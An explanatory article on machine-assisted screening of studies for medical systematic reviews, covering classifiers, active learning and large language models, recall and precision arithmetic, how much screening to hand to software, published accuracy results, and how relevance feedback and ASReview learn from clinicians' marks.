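# Clinician control and transparency in machine-assisted screening of medical studies

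## How studies are screened for a medical evidence review

A systematic review answers a question by finding and assessing all relevant research under rules fixed in advance. Medical researchers use these reviews to determine whether a treatment works, how accurate a test is or what harm a drug may do. A search of medical databases commonly returns thousands of records, each usually a title and an abstract. Only a few belong in the review. Screening means deciding, record by record, which studies may belong. Software now ranks the records, suggests decisions or makes them itself. Clinicians who rely on it need to know what happens to the records that nobody reads.

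Reviewers follow rules for finding and selecting studies in order to limit bias. An author who gathers papers informally may unintentionally choose the ones that support their own views. Lasserson, Thomas and Higgins (2024) identify this as the main problem with unplanned searching and selection. Their chapter, *Starting a review*, opens the handbook of Cochrane, an international organisation that produces systematic reviews. They add that treatment decisions, drug licensing and insurance coverage all depend on reviews.

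Most doctors encounter the results of evidence reviews through guidelines. *Clinical Practice Guidelines We Can Trust* (2011), a report by the Institute of Medicine, an American advisory body, defines guidelines as recommendations that draw on a systematic review and an assessment of the benefits and harms of the alternatives. Few doctors could read all the studies themselves. The Institute reported that the number of randomised trials published in MEDLINE, a database of medical literature, rose from 5,000 a year in 1978–1985 to 25,000 a year in 1994–2001.

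### From question to answer

Cochrane's *Selecting studies* (2022), a set of training slides, lists ten steps in a review. The team defines the question, plans the eligibility criteria, plans the methods and searches for studies. It then screens the studies by applying the criteria, collects data from those that remain, assesses their risk of bias, analyses the results, interprets them and later updates the review. The criteria usually specify the patients, treatment, comparison and outcomes a study must cover. The team writes the criteria into a protocol before it sees the records, so that a study's findings cannot influence the decision to include it.

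Screening has two rounds. In the first, reviewers read only titles and abstracts and remove studies that are plainly irrelevant. Cochrane advises them to "be inclusive", so a record that leaves the reader unsure goes forward. In the second, they read the full text of the remaining studies and check it against every criterion. Two people should work independently in both rounds to guard against error, and settle disagreements by discussion or through a third person. NHMRC's *Selecting studies and data extraction*, which is Australian guidance for guideline developers, allows one person to screen the titles and abstracts, preferably with a second checking a random sample, but still requires two for the full texts.

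Reviewers want machine help because they must screen many records to find a few relevant ones. Chan, He and colleagues (2025), in *A comprehensive systematic review dataset is a rich resource for training*, report that searches of more than ten thousand records are not uncommon, that about 3% of records are relevant on average, and that the final set is typically smaller than 50. They cite an estimate of 67 weeks for a whole review. The New Republic's overview *How AI Is Reshaping Science's Most Trusted Tool* (January 2026) gives 10 to 14 months for a medical review. Both describe reading abstracts as the slowest part.

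### Who does the screening

In a Cochrane review, the screeners belong to a team that knows both the topic and review methods. Cochrane will not publish a review that one person proposes to do alone. Lasserson and colleagues argue that the team needs topic experts because somebody has to understand the condition and how the treatment is given in practice. They reject the argument, made by some methodologists, that topic experts should be excluded because they already have opinions about what works.

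Practising clinicians often screen the studies for medical guidelines. Harmsen, de Groot and colleagues (2024) report in *Machine learning to optimize literature screening in medical guideline development* that the Netherlands has some 650 guidelines for specialist care, which answer about 12,000 clinical questions. An information specialist runs the search for a question, two clinicians independently screen the titles and abstracts, and a guideline methodologist then reviews their selection. Most of these clinicians have little practice in screening and do it alongside their clinical work. For the 14 searches that Harmsen and colleagues examined, 24 clinicians screened 5,021 abstracts, with a recorded screening time of 3,766 minutes, or nearly 63 hours.

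A third group curates Epistemonikos, a database of medical evidence that began in 2009 and has its roots in Chile. Rada, Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Epistemonikos*, counted more than 300,000 systematic reviews in the database and more than 1,000 collaborators who help check them. They also estimated that 104 new systematic reviews appear every day, so a doctor with a question may now find a dozen overlapping reviews and not know which studies they share.

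Epistemonikos deals with that overlap using what it calls an evidence matrix, a table for one clinical question, such as whether vaccines containing thimerosal are linked to autism. Each row is a systematic review, each column is a primary study (one that collected data from people directly), and the cells show which review cites which study. To build a matrix, the software starts from a single review and adds every other review that shares at least one included study with it, along with all the studies those reviews include. Rada, Peña and colleagues say in *How to create a matrix of evidence in Epistemonikos* that this first version takes a few minutes.

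The remaining steps are slow. As Epistemonikos describes its procedure, a collaborator removes reviews and studies that do not answer the question, the software looks for more reviews that share studies with those that remain, and a second collaborator checks the first collaborator's decisions. Citation searches in three outside databases follow, and any relevant reviews found are added to the matrix with their studies. Donoso-Guzmán and Parra, in *An Interactive Relevance Feedback Interface for Evidence-Based Health Care* (2018), report from Epistemonikos data for 2010 to 2016 that physicians needed two to six months to turn the first version of a matrix into the final one. Much of that time went into searching by hand for studies the matrix lacked, since the software can only propose studies that an earlier review has included.

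### Three kinds of machine help

The oldest kind of help is a classifier trained on records that people have already judged. The program learns which words and other features are associated with acceptance or rejection. It then scores each new record, and a cut-off turns the score into a decision. The Epistemonikos database uses a classifier to recognise systematic reviews among incoming records. Rada and colleagues trained a random forest (a method that pools the votes of many simple decision trees) on four fifths of 144,332 records that human screeners had judged, and tested it on the rest. Records with a high score enter the database at once, and people check them afterwards. People also check the records the classifier rejects, starting with those that scored just below the cut-off. The classifier also scores records that a human screener has rejected, so that a second person can recheck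 any with a high score.

Recognising a systematic review is easier than judging whether a trial fits a particular question, because systematic reviews share the same features whatever their subject. Chan and colleagues attempted the harder task by training a small language model on 7,458 Cochrane reviews. They gave it each review's title, background, objectives and selection criteria, along with the included and excluded studies, so that it could screen for a new review without further examples. On average, the model found more than 95% of the included studies. It missed about 8% in reviews on HIV, a topic held out of the training, but did not have this problem with heart disease, which was also held out. A clinician cannot tell beforehand whether the model's performance on her own topic will be more like its performance on HIV or on heart disease.

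In active learning, the program learns to rank records during the review, so it needs no data from earlier screening. The reviewer marks a few records as relevant or irrelevant, and the program trains on those marks and moves the remaining records most likely to be relevant to the top of the list. The reviewer then marks more records, and the program ranks the rest again. The program only sets the reading order, and the reviewer makes every decision to include or exclude a record until she stops reading, which excludes all the records she hasn't read.

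The newest kind is a large language model, a general-purpose text system such as GPT-4. The user gives it the eligibility criteria in ordinary words, then the records, and it returns a verdict on each record, with a written reason if the user asks. It doesn't need past screening decisions or a set of records the user has already marked. In early 2025, Chan and colleagues called the results so far disappointing, but they had a 2023 model in mind and their judgement is now dated. A complaint in The New Republic, less tied to any one model, is that repeating the same request at a different time, or slightly changing its wording, can produce a different selection of studies.

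### What the scores mean

Claims about all of these tools come as percentages. For example, suppose a search returns 5,000 records, of which 50 are relevant, and a tool screens them with 96% recall and 80% specificity.

| | Relevant | Irrelevant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool passes on | 48 | 990 | 1,038 |
| Tool rejects | 2 | 3,960 | 3,962 |
| Total | 50 | 4,950 | 5,000 |

Recall, which medical papers often call sensitivity, is the share of all relevant studies that the process finds, here 48 of 50, or 96%. Specificity is the share of irrelevant records that it correctly rejects, here 3,960 of 4,950, or 80%. Precision is the share of the selected records that are relevant. The clinician who takes over from the tool has 1,038 records to read, of which 48 are relevant, so precision is 4.6%.

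That looks dismal beside the other two figures, yet nothing has gone wrong. Precision depends on how rare the relevant records are as well as on the tool. If *p* is the share of relevant records in the pile, then

precision = (recall × *p*) / (recall × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)).

With *p* at 1%, as in this example, precision is 4.6%. At 3%, which Chan and colleagues give as the average, the same tool would reach about 13%. The Epistemonikos classifier has almost the same recall and specificity as the tool in the example, 96.8% and 80.4%, but Rada and colleagues report a precision of 92.2% for it because about 71% of their records were systematic reviews. You can therefore infer almost nothing from one collection's precision about precision in another collection with a different share of relevant records.

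Overall accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is misleading in this setting. The tool in the example gets 4,008 of 5,000 decisions right, or 80%. A program that rejected every record would be 99% accurate because 4,950 of the records are irrelevant, but it would miss all 50 relevant ones.

Calculating all these figures requires knowing which 50 records are relevant. In a test, investigators score the tool against a reference set, a list of studies they treat as the correct answer. Nobody has such a list in a live review, so the clinician cannot see that two studies are missing.

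### Why a missed study costs more

The tool's two kinds of error affect the people involved very unequally. An irrelevant record adds reading time. Harmsen and colleagues cite an estimate of 0.9 minutes per abstract and 7 minutes per full text for each reviewer, so the 990 irrelevant records in the example take one reader about 15 hours at the abstract stage and are then discarded. Reading all 5,000 abstracts would have taken 75 hours.

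A study missed during screening is hard to notice because the later steps of the review use only the studies that passed. Unless someone finds it another way, such as in the reference list of an included paper, it stays out of the analysis. Donoso-Guzmán and Parra warn that a few missing papers can make the review's answer wrong, and that clinicians may then treat patients by outdated protocols. Reviewers therefore tune screening tools for recall and accept low precision. For the same reason, 95% recall has become the usual threshold for considering an automated screener good enough, as Chan and colleagues note.

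It is a rough standard. With 50 relevant studies, it permits two misses, and it counts every study equally. Missing two small trials that agree with the other 48 would hardly change the result. But if one of the missed studies were the only large trial, or the only one to report a serious side effect, the review could reach the wrong conclusion despite 96% recall.

### Control and transparency

The clinician who signs off the selection is answerable for relevant studies that the tool missed, even though she cannot see them, so she has a stake in control and transparency. Control means that she can change what the tool does by correcting a mark, moving a cut-off, rewriting a criterion or overruling a rejection. Transparency means that she can see what the tool did and why, for example which records it set aside and which words counted against them.

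Donoso-Guzmán and Parra argue for giving clinicians both control and transparency in machine-assisted screening. They write that experts usually want more control over such systems than lay users do, and that people who screen medical evidence need to find papers in a way they can understand and trust. They built EpistAid, an experimental screening tool, on that premise. Much of the research they cite for it comes from recommender systems and general search, where a bad suggestion does the user little harm, so it may not apply to clinicians.

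The three kinds of machine help differ in how much control and transparency they give the clinician. A trained classifier reflects other people's past decisions, and its user can often change only the cut-off. A ranking that learns from the clinician's own decisions during the review gives her a good deal of control, but it may never show her why it placed a record near the bottom. A large language model gives a fluent reason for every decision, but that reason may not describe how the model reached it. When she rewords a criterion to correct one decision, she may also change others she agreed with.

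## Deciding how much the machine may decide

Before screening begins, a clinician who adopts a screening tool has to decide which decisions it may make. The same software can often fill several roles, from ranking the records to doing all the screening. The most important consideration in choosing a role is which of the tool's errors a person can still correct.

### Five roles

The clinician keeps the most control when the machine only ranks the records. She still reads all of them, so she will eventually read a relevant study even if the machine ranks it near the bottom. She can correct every error the machine makes, but she saves hardly any reading.

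If the team stops before the end of the list, the clinician can still discard irrelevant records that the program ranked high, but she will miss any relevant study below the stopping point. The completeness of the review therefore depends on the stopping rule, the criterion for ending the reading.

A machine can also act as second reviewer, replacing one of the two people Cochrane asks to screen independently. *Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening* (2026) distinguishes this arrangement, in which a person has already classified every record, from one in which the machine screens first and a person reviews its work. Because the clinician has read the records herself, she catches studies the machine misses, and the machine catches some that she misses. The review loses an eligible study only if both reject it or if whoever settles their disagreement decides wrongly.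 Vivekanantha, Son and colleagues (2026), in *Using a large language model as a third reviewer*, were more cautious still and added GPT-5 to two human reviewers reading orthopaedic full texts.

The clinician gives up much more control when the machine excludes records that nobody has read. She can remove irrelevant records that it passes on, but she won't see the relevant ones it rejected unless she looks for them. In the earlier example of 5,000 records, the tool rejected 3,962, two of which were relevant. If she checked a random tenth of the rejected records, she would have about a one-in-five chance of finding at least one of those two studies.

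*Using full agreement across multiple large language models for title-and-abstract screening* describes a more cautious version. Three models judge each record independently. Their decision stands if all three agree, and otherwise a person decides. Before that, several people screen 10–20% of the records, and the team can drop the method if the models do badly on that sample. In the example, a 20% sample would contain about ten relevant studies. A workflow with a true recall of only 74% would still find all ten about one time in twenty, so a perfect score on the sample is weaker evidence of high recall than it may seem.

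Defaults also affect how much the machine decides. *ReviewPilot* (Xue, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that asks a language model to name the rule behind each exclusion and quote the words that triggered it. If the program cannot find the quoted words in the record, it flags the exclusion for a person to check, but the record stays excluded. A clinician who never opens the flags loses any relevant study among the flagged records.

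With the most automation, the machine does all the screening, including the full-text stage, and produces a list of studies. The clinician can spot a study that should not be on the list, but she can notice a missing one only if she already knows it exists.

A tool can miss more relevant studies as the sole screener than as a second reviewer. *The semi-automation of title and abstract screening* simulated both roles for Abstrackr, an older active-learning tool, using two finished reviews. Alone, Abstrackr missed 6 studies (13%) in a review of biomarkers and 2 (5%) in one of brain injury. A single human reviewer would have missed 1 in the biomarker review and 2 in the brain injury review. Abstrackr and a human reviewer together missed none in either review, but the pairing saved about half as much work. In the brain injury review, it spared people 6,062 screening decisions, compared with 12,324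 when Abstrackr worked alone.

### The argument for clinician control

The usual argument for leaving decisions with the clinician begins with the claim that eligibility needs judgement. *Automated approaches to identifying clinical trials based on title and abstract* (Kwok, Wallbank and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how much judgement. Pairs of trained reviewers screened 10,793 records for PEDro, a database of physiotherapy trials. The criteria look simple. A trial had to compare at least two treatments, one of them relevant to physiotherapy, in suitable patients and with random allocation. The reviewers agreed on 89.9% of the records, but because most records were irrelevant, chance alone would have produced agreement on about 81%. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.48. The reviewers disagreed about 1,090 records, compared with 1,439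 in the whole set that were found to be relevant.

Given disagreement on that scale, the written rules evidently don't settle every record, and some decisions depend on who makes them. An investigator who scores a tool against the final agreed list is therefore partly testing whether its decisions match those of the reviewers whose views prevailed.

Many exclusions need little judgement. A study in mice is easy to rule out, but a trial that mixes eligible and ineligible patients is harder. *Successful incorporation of single reviewer assessments during systematic review screening* reports sensitivity between 98% and 100% for a scheme that accepts one person's exclusion when the record fails several criteria or a more objective one. People made those decisions, but the results suggest where a clinician might let a machine decide alone.

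Criteria also shift as the reviewer reads, because the protocol cannot foresee every borderline case. Xue and colleagues designed ReviewPilot on the assumption that researchers refine their criteria along the way. When a criterion changes, the program marks the affected decisions as outdated until someone runs it again. A clinician who decides at record 2,000 what counts as "usual care" would have to reread the first 1,999 to be consistent, whereas software can easily screen them again. Because criteria shift, the clinician should control the definitions, but that is not a good reason for her to make every decision by hand.

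With a large language model, a clinician controls the definitions by writing the prompt. *PARIS* (2026) cites a test of 18 models on three reviews, in which the models cut one reviewer's workload by 33% to 93% and depended strongly on the wording of the criteria. Adam, Abosabie and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt engineering of large language models for paper screening in medical meta-analyses*, tried 515 prompts on four published reviews. Adding the review's selection criteria raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by about 8 percentage points. But recall was higher when the prompt was shorter and gave less information about the review. A clinician who spells out her criteria may therefore get fewer irrelevant studies and miss more of the relevant ones.

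The rest of the argument is that wrongly excluded records are seldom discovered. This is also true when a person screens alone, and a lone reviewer leaves no scores to help a colleague find the doubtful cases. The objection applies to any screener whose work nobody checks, and how strongly it counts against machines depends on how many studies people miss.

### How many studies people miss

Gartlehner, Affengruber and colleagues (2020), in *Single-reviewer abstract screening missed 13 percent of relevant studies*, measured this in a randomised trial on Cochrane Crowd, an online platform for volunteer screeners. The 280 participants came from 60 countries. After a training exercise, 159 of them screened up to 100 abstracts each on a drug topic, and the other 121 did the same on a public health topic. Together they made 24,942 decisions on 2,000 abstracts, about 12 per abstract. The investigators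 compared these decisions with the selections in two published systematic reviews.

One person screening alone missed 13% of the relevant studies, a sensitivity of 86.6%, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values that the data support) of 80.6% to 91.2%. Two people missed 3%, a sensitivity of 97.5% (95.1% to 98.8%). But two people also let more irrelevant records through, and specificity fell from 79.2% to 68.7%.

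Gartlehner and colleagues randomised participants to topics, not to working alone or in pairs, and calculated the figures for one and for two reviewers from the resulting decisions. The participants were not a review team with clinicians who knew the topic, so the 13% may not apply to two specialists working on their own guideline.

Human screening performance varies widely. In the 2026 treatment review *Cognitive bias modification for social anxiety*, the Cochrane Crowd found 109 of 123 eligible studies (89%). The review team attributed the missed studies to a population that was hard to define and a training module with only five practice records. *Increasing the efficiency of study selection for systematic reviews* cites an earlier analysis in which single screening missed a median of 5% of studies (range 0 to 58%). A clinician who asks whether the machine is "as good as a human" therefore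 needs to specify the human screener and the topic.

Two reviewers do well because they tend to miss different studies. If each misses 13.4% and their errors are unrelated, both will miss the same study 1.8% of the time. The trial found 2.5%, so the errors overlapped only a little. A machine could work well as the second reviewer for the same reason. A clinician who misses 13.4% and a tool that misses 10% would both miss the same study 1.3% of the time if their errors were unrelated. Their errors may well be related, since both can misjudge an abstract that never mentions its control group. Still, *Characteristics and recovery methods of studies falsely excluded during literature screening* puts the time that teams could save by dropping the second human at about 60%.

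### otto-SR and the claim to beat two humans

The boldest case for handing over the whole job comes from otto-SR, a workflow in which OpenAI's GPT-4.1 screens records and o3-mini-high extracts data. Cao (2025), in *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, reports 96.7% sensitivity for otto-SR's screening, compared with 81.7% for the traditional two-person method. Specificity was almost equal, at 97.9% for otto-SR and 98.1% for the traditional method. The team then ran otto-SR on an entire issue of 12 Cochrane reviews, with 146,000 citations, in two days.

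The meaning of the comparison depends on how the team made its reference set, which the preprint's abstract does not explain. If the reference set was the list of studies in published reviews, the human pairs were trying to reproduce other people's decisions, just as the machine was. If the team corrected the list after looking at the machine's finds, the machine's results influenced the standard used to judge it. The human pairs also did surprisingly badly, missing about 18% of the relevant studies, compared with 3% in the trial by Gartlehner and colleagues. Harder topics or less practised reviewers might explain the difference, but anyone who quotes the machine's 15-point lead should know which explanation applies.

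The results on the Cochrane reviews raise similar questions. The system wrongly excluded a median of 0 studies per review, with an interquartile range (the middle half of the results) of 0 to 0.25. An upper quartile above zero means that some of the 12 reviews lost a study, which seems inconsistent with Cao's figure of 64 out of 64 studies correctly identified. The system also found 54 studies that the team judged eligible and the original reviewers had probably missed. That may be its most valuable result, but readers need to know whether the person who judged those studies eligible could see the machine's decision.

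The people who built otto-SR also tested it. According to UBC Wiki, a medical student at the University of Toronto leads the project, and as of 2026 the team had not released the tool to the public, which makes it hard for outsiders to repeat the test. A project page for otto-SR, *Automating Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, says that the work has not passed peer review and should not guide clinical practice. The claim that two days replaced 12 work-years assumes one year per review, as *Why can't Epidemiology be automated (yet)?* (2025) observes. The result may still be right, and models have improved since GPT-4.1, but this strong claim has not yet been checked independently.

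### A test on Cochrane reviews

Sung, Altahsh and Garrison (2026), in *AI-Assisted Systematic Review*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They repeated the database searches of the 25 most recent Cochrane reviews, as of May 2025, that had at least five included studies. GPT-5 Thinking (August 2025 version) then ranked the abstracts, using a prompt that contained the review's criteria and one example of an included trial. For ten of the reviews, they also used ASReview, an active-learning program. They started it with three included abstracts and marked up to 500 more in the order it presented them.

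Neither tool met the preset standard for "high utility", which was to place every eligible study among the top 500 abstracts or in the top 15%.

GPT-5 ranked 144,120 abstracts. The top 15% contained 425 of the 535 main reports of included studies (79%) and 383 of the 588 supplementary papers, such as protocols and subgroup analyses (65%). The lowest-ranked main report came after 89% of the abstracts, and the lowest-ranked supplementary paper after 96%. ASReview did better at the top of its lists, with 373 of 419 included papers among the first 500, but the other 46 (11%) had not been found when the marking stopped. Sung and colleagues could not explain why some included studies ranked so low. They concluded that a human must still read every abstract, unless the team is doing a looser kind of review in which missing some studies is acceptable.

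A pass mark that requires every study is very strict. The pairs of volunteers in Gartlehner's trial, who missed 3%, would also have failed it. But GPT-5 fell much further short, and a clinician who had read only the top 15% would have missed a fifth of the main reports. The result for ASReview is harder to interpret. Its ten searches averaged about 8,000 abstracts, so 500 is only about 6% of an average search, and Sung and colleagues accept that marking a reasonable number of further abstracts might have turned up the remaining studies. They also tested only ranking, so their results are evidence against stopping early at a fixed point but have little bearing on using a machine as second reviewer.

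### What the newer tests add

Most of the accuracy studies published in 2026 tested models from 2024 or early 2025. Kwok and colleagues tested the products clinicians are most likely to have, ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot, running GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and GPT-4 Turbo. Recall was 88% for ChatGPT and 87% for Copilot, so each missed about one relevant trial in eight. Reaching that recall took 4,000 records that people had already labelled. With only 100, recall was 63% for ChatGPT and 1% for Copilot. Older types of classifier had better accuracy and precision than the chat products.

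Adam and colleagues used Llama 3 and Mistral Large, whose training data ended between March 2023 and June 2024. Averaged over all prompts, including poor ones, recall was 83.6% and specificity 36.6%. Newer models probably exceed those averages, and better prompts certainly would. In August 2026, *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews of randomized controlled trials* reported at least 90% recall on titles and abstracts in all five reviews it covered, for both Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1. Qwen 2.5 left people less to read, but its recall was only 77–89%. *Closing the screening gap but not the writing gap* reports 82–93% recall and 95–99% specificity on two questions about liver disease.

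The results differ for full texts. *Will generative AI help solve systematic literature reviews?* covers a two-year programme with 20,594 titles and abstracts and 2,066 full texts. Sensitivity was 89–98% in the first round and at least 99% in the second. But specificity in the second round was only 6–22%, so the tools missed few relevant studies largely because they rejected few studies at all. The programme had deliberately tuned its systems for sensitivity, and concluded that they were a strong aid to experts but "not yet" an independent agent.

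Developers and vendors report the highest scores. Zhan, Suvada and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating the pace and accuracy of systematic reviews using AI*, built Review Copilot on a December 2023 version of GPT-4. It found 99.2% of the relevant records at the title and abstract stage, with a specificity of 83.6%. Three of the four test reviews had authors who also worked on the tool. All four had appeared by 2022, so they may have been in the model's training data. Adam and colleagues guarded against this by choosing reviews published after their models' training ended.

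The company behind Elicit, a commercial review tool, claims that it screens abstracts with 97% sensitivity and 93% specificity, compared with 98% and 69% for a pair of human reviewers. The human figures match those from Gartlehner's volunteers, who screened different abstracts on different topics. If the figures come from that study, they can't be fairly compared with Elicit's.

ReviewPilot, published in October 2026, used the current models gpt-6-luna, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash. Xue and colleagues tested it on 5,614 records about four infectious diseases, of which experts had included 854. Its best macro F1 was 0.776. That score averages performance on the included and excluded records, so a clinician cannot tell from it how many relevant studies were missed. The team had also refined its method using scores from the same records, and ran each model once. The newest models therefore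 still lack the test that would matter most to a clinician, an independent measurement of recall on unfamiliar medical reviews.

Better models may not remove the differences between topics. *Faster but Not Truer, Part 1*, a scoping review of October 2026, finds that results vary more between reviews than between models. GPT-4 had a sensitivity of 96% in one of the studies it covers and 42% in another. The scoping review concludes that such a tool suits the role of second screener, with a person settling disagreements, and that it should not screen alone. Cochrane and three other review organisations take the same position. On the present evidence, this is the sensible default. A clinician can gain a good deal from a tool whose recall on her topic is uncertain, provided somebody reads the records it rejects.

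### Would the missed study have changed the answer?

Kusa and Knoth (2023), in *Outcome-based Evaluation of Systematic Review Automation*, propose scoring a tool by how its misses change the review's results, to distinguish harmless misses from serious ones. They recalculate the review's combined estimates using only the studies the tool found, then compare the results with the originals. They check how far the estimate moved, whether it left the original confidence interval, whether it came out too high or too low, whether the effect reversed direction, and whether enough studies remain to calculate it at all.

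Their invented example has five trials with a combined risk ratio of 2.65, which means that the event was 2.65 times as common in the treated group as in the control group. A tool that found only one of the five trials would have a recall of 20%, whichever trial it found. One large trial gives a risk ratio of 2.63, close to the combined result, but another trial gives 0.52, which favours the treatment instead of the control.

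To test how often missed studies affect a review's results, Kusa and Knoth removed publications at random from 32 Cochrane reviews with 824 outcomes in total, and repeated this 20 times. Removing one publication per review lowered average recall to 92% and changed 4.6% of the outcomes. Removing five lowered it to 63% and changed 24%. Most outcomes were therefore less affected than the fall in recall suggests, and those counted as changed include some with very small numerical shifts. With five publications removed, 88 outcomes no longer had their original direction, but about 80 of these had no studies left to calculate from, and about 8 actually reversed.

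The outcomes that disappeared should worry a clinician more than those that reversed. Half of the outcomes in these reviews rested on one or two studies. If a tool misses the only trial that measured a particular harm, the review will report no figure for that harm, and a reader may assume that nobody has studied it.

The simulation is a limited guide to real tools. Kusa and Knoth removed publications at random, but a tool is more likely to miss papers that have something in common, such as unusual vocabulary or an abstract with little detail, and those papers may also have similar results. The method also needs a finished review for comparison, so it can test a tool on past questions but cannot confirm that the tool is working well during a new review. The simulation covers only reviews of treatments.

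Studies of real shortcuts give mixed results. Kusa and Knoth cite an analysis of 60 Cochrane reviews in which searching fewer sources led to the opposite conclusion in only 2% of cases. *Increasing the efficiency of study selection for systematic reviews* cites one study in which screening by a single person left the conclusions unchanged, and another in which it changed them substantially in 3 of 6 cases. Waffenschmidt (2019) found that studies missed by experienced reviewers made little or no difference to the combined results. But the studies that otto-SR added made results newly significant in 2 of its 12 Cochrane reviews and removed significance in 1. If those additions were sound, the human reviewers had missed studies that affected the results.

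### Evidence to ask for

The less a person can correct, the more the clinician should know about the tool before she relies on it.

| Role of the machine | Errors a person can still catch | Evidence to ask for first |
|---|---|---|
| Orders the records; a person reads all | All of the machine's errors | Signs that relevant studies come early on similar topics |
| Orders the records; the team stops early | Irrelevant records placed high, but no study below the stopping point | Recall at the stopping point on several similar reviews, with the worst result as well as the average |
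| Acts as second reviewer | Any study that either the person or the machine passes | Recall of the person and machine together, against two people on the same records, and how often both miss the same study |
| Excludes records unseen | Irrelevant records it passes; wrong rejections only through spot checks | Recall on the clinician's own topic, from a double-screened sample with enough relevant studies to be informative, and the effect of the misses on the review's results |
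| Does the whole screening | Studies on the final list that do not belong | All of the above from people who did not build the tool, for the model version in use, over repeated runs, with a reference set made without the tool's help |

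## Teaching the system by marking studies relevant or not

A program can learn from the clinician's marks either by rewriting a search query (relevance feedback) or by retraining a classifier (active learning). The clinician steers a large language model mainly by rewording her criteria.

### How relevance feedback works

EpistAid, an experimental tool built by Donoso-Guzmán and Parra, writes every search query for the clinician. She picks one systematic review on her question, called the seed review, and the program makes the first query from the words in its title and abstract. It compares that query with about 391,000 records from the Epistemonikos database and shows her the best matches. She drags each into a relevant or an irrelevant pile. Once she has marked at least five, she can ask for more, and the program rewrites the query from her marks and searches again.

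The program treats each record as a list of word counts. It drops common words such as "the", ignores word order and cuts words to their stems, so "surgery" and "surgeries" count as the same word. EpistAid also drops every word of fewer than three letters, including a cardiologist's "MI" or "HF", because short abbreviations mean different things in different specialties.

Rocchio's formula is one way to rewrite the query:

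new query = α × old query + β × mean of relevant records − γ × mean of irrelevant records

The first term keeps the search close to where it started, and α sets how close. The second adds the average word counts of the records the clinician accepted, so words common in those records gain weight. The third subtracts the average word counts of the records she rejected. If β and γ are equal, a word that is equally common in accepted and rejected records keeps the weight it had in the first term.

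One of the questions Donoso-Guzmán and Parra used to test EpistAid was whether low-molecular-weight heparin, a drug against blood clots, is safe during pregnancy. Suppose the program counts only the words heparin, pregnancy and surgery, in that order, and the seed review gives the query (1, 1, 1). The clinician marks some records. The relevant ones average (1, 2, 0) and the irrelevant ones (1, 0, 2). With α = 1 and β = γ = 0.5,

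(1, 1, 1) + 0.5 × (1, 2, 0) − 0.5 × (1, 0, 2) = (1, 2, 0).

The weight of "pregnancy" has now doubled, the weight of "surgery" is zero, and the weight of "heparin" is unchanged. To score a record, the program multiplies each word count by that word's weight in the query and adds up the results.

| Query | Score of record A (2, 0, 2) | Score of record B (1, 2, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Before any marks: (1, 1, 1) | 4 | 3 |
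| After correct marks: (1, 2, 0) | 2 | 5 |
| After swapped marks: (1, 0, 2) | 6 | 1 |

The correct marks move record B, about pregnancy, above record A, about surgery. If the clinician swaps the relevant and not relevant marks, record A stays above record B by a larger margin than before. Correcting the marks in the next round only returns the query to (1, 1, 1), because the formula adjusts the previous query, which still contains the mistake. She needs another round of correct marks to reach (1, 2, 0).

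The formula uses averages, which reduces the effect of a single mistake. If she accepts two records like B and accidentally accepts one with the counts (1, 0, 2), record B still scores higher than record A, 4.3 to 2.7. A mistake matters most early, when each mark makes up a large part of the average.

The values of α, β and γ also matter, though the clinician may never see them. Donoso-Guzmán and Parra set α and β to 0.25 and γ to 0.5, and added a fourth weight not in the formula above. If their γ has its usual role, a rejection counts twice as much as an acceptance. In the formula above, these values would give heparin a weight of zero and surgery a negative weight. A record on heparin for pregnant women having surgery, (1, 1, 1), would score 0, although it may well be relevant.

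A mark also doesn't include the clinician's reason. The clinician may reject a surgical record because it is a case report, but the program lowers the weight of every word in it, including "surgery".

### Feedback with BM25

BM25 is another formula for comparing a query with a record. In the Rocchio example, ten mentions of pregnancy count ten times as much as one. In BM25, each further mention adds less than the one before. With EpistAid's setting (k₁ = 1.7), and leaving out the usual correction for text length, one mention counts as 1, two count as 1.46 and ten count as 2.31, and the total never exceeds 2.7.

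The marks also enter the calculation differently. In the textbook form of BM25 feedback, each word gets the weight

log [ (*p* / (1 − *p*)) ÷ (*q* / (1 − *q*)) ],

where *p* is the share of accepted records that contain the word and *q* is its share among all the other records in the database. If "pregnancy" occurs in 80% of the accepted records and 5% of the rest, its weight is 4.3. If "surgery" occurs in 10% of the accepted records and 20% of the rest, its weight is −0.8. The clinician's rejections have almost no effect, since they are a handful among the hundreds of thousands of records behind *q*. With Rocchio, she can push surgical trials down by rejecting them. With this form of BM25, she has to accept enough records that don't mention surgery.

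Donoso-Guzmán and Parra simulated 1,067 clinical questions with a marker who never made a mistake. With both methods, recall barely rose after the fifth or sixth query.

### How active learning works

Donoso-Guzmán and Parra chose relevance feedback over active learning because it resembles how people look at some results, judge them and rephrase the query when they search. Active learning usually begins after the search, when the team uploads the records it found and the program ranks that fixed collection. Van de Schoot, de Bruin and colleagues (2020) acknowledge in *Open Source Software for Efficient and Transparent Reviews* that the program cannot find a study the search missed, and they suggest that teams use the time they save to search more broadly.

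The screening program ASReview typically starts from at least one record the clinician knows is relevant and one she knows is irrelevant. She then marks one record at a time, and after each mark the program starts training a new model unless one is already in training. With a fast model, the new ranking is usually ready before she finishes reading the next abstract. The program doesn't use author names or citations, so an author's fame can't raise a record's rank.

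The default model has changed since 2020, and ASReview (2026) now recommends ELAS u4, which counts single words and pairs of words and gives less weight to those that are common throughout the collection. Using pairs means that "pregnant rats" can count against a record even though "pregnant" counts in its favour. A support vector machine then calculates the boundary that best separates accepted records from rejected ones, and scores each unread record by which side it falls on and how far it is from the boundary. Because relevant records are rare, the program gives them extra weight in training.

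ASReview trains each new model on all the current marks, so a mistake the clinician has corrected doesn't affect the next model. Rocchio's formula builds each new query from the old one, so the mistake still has an effect after it is corrected.

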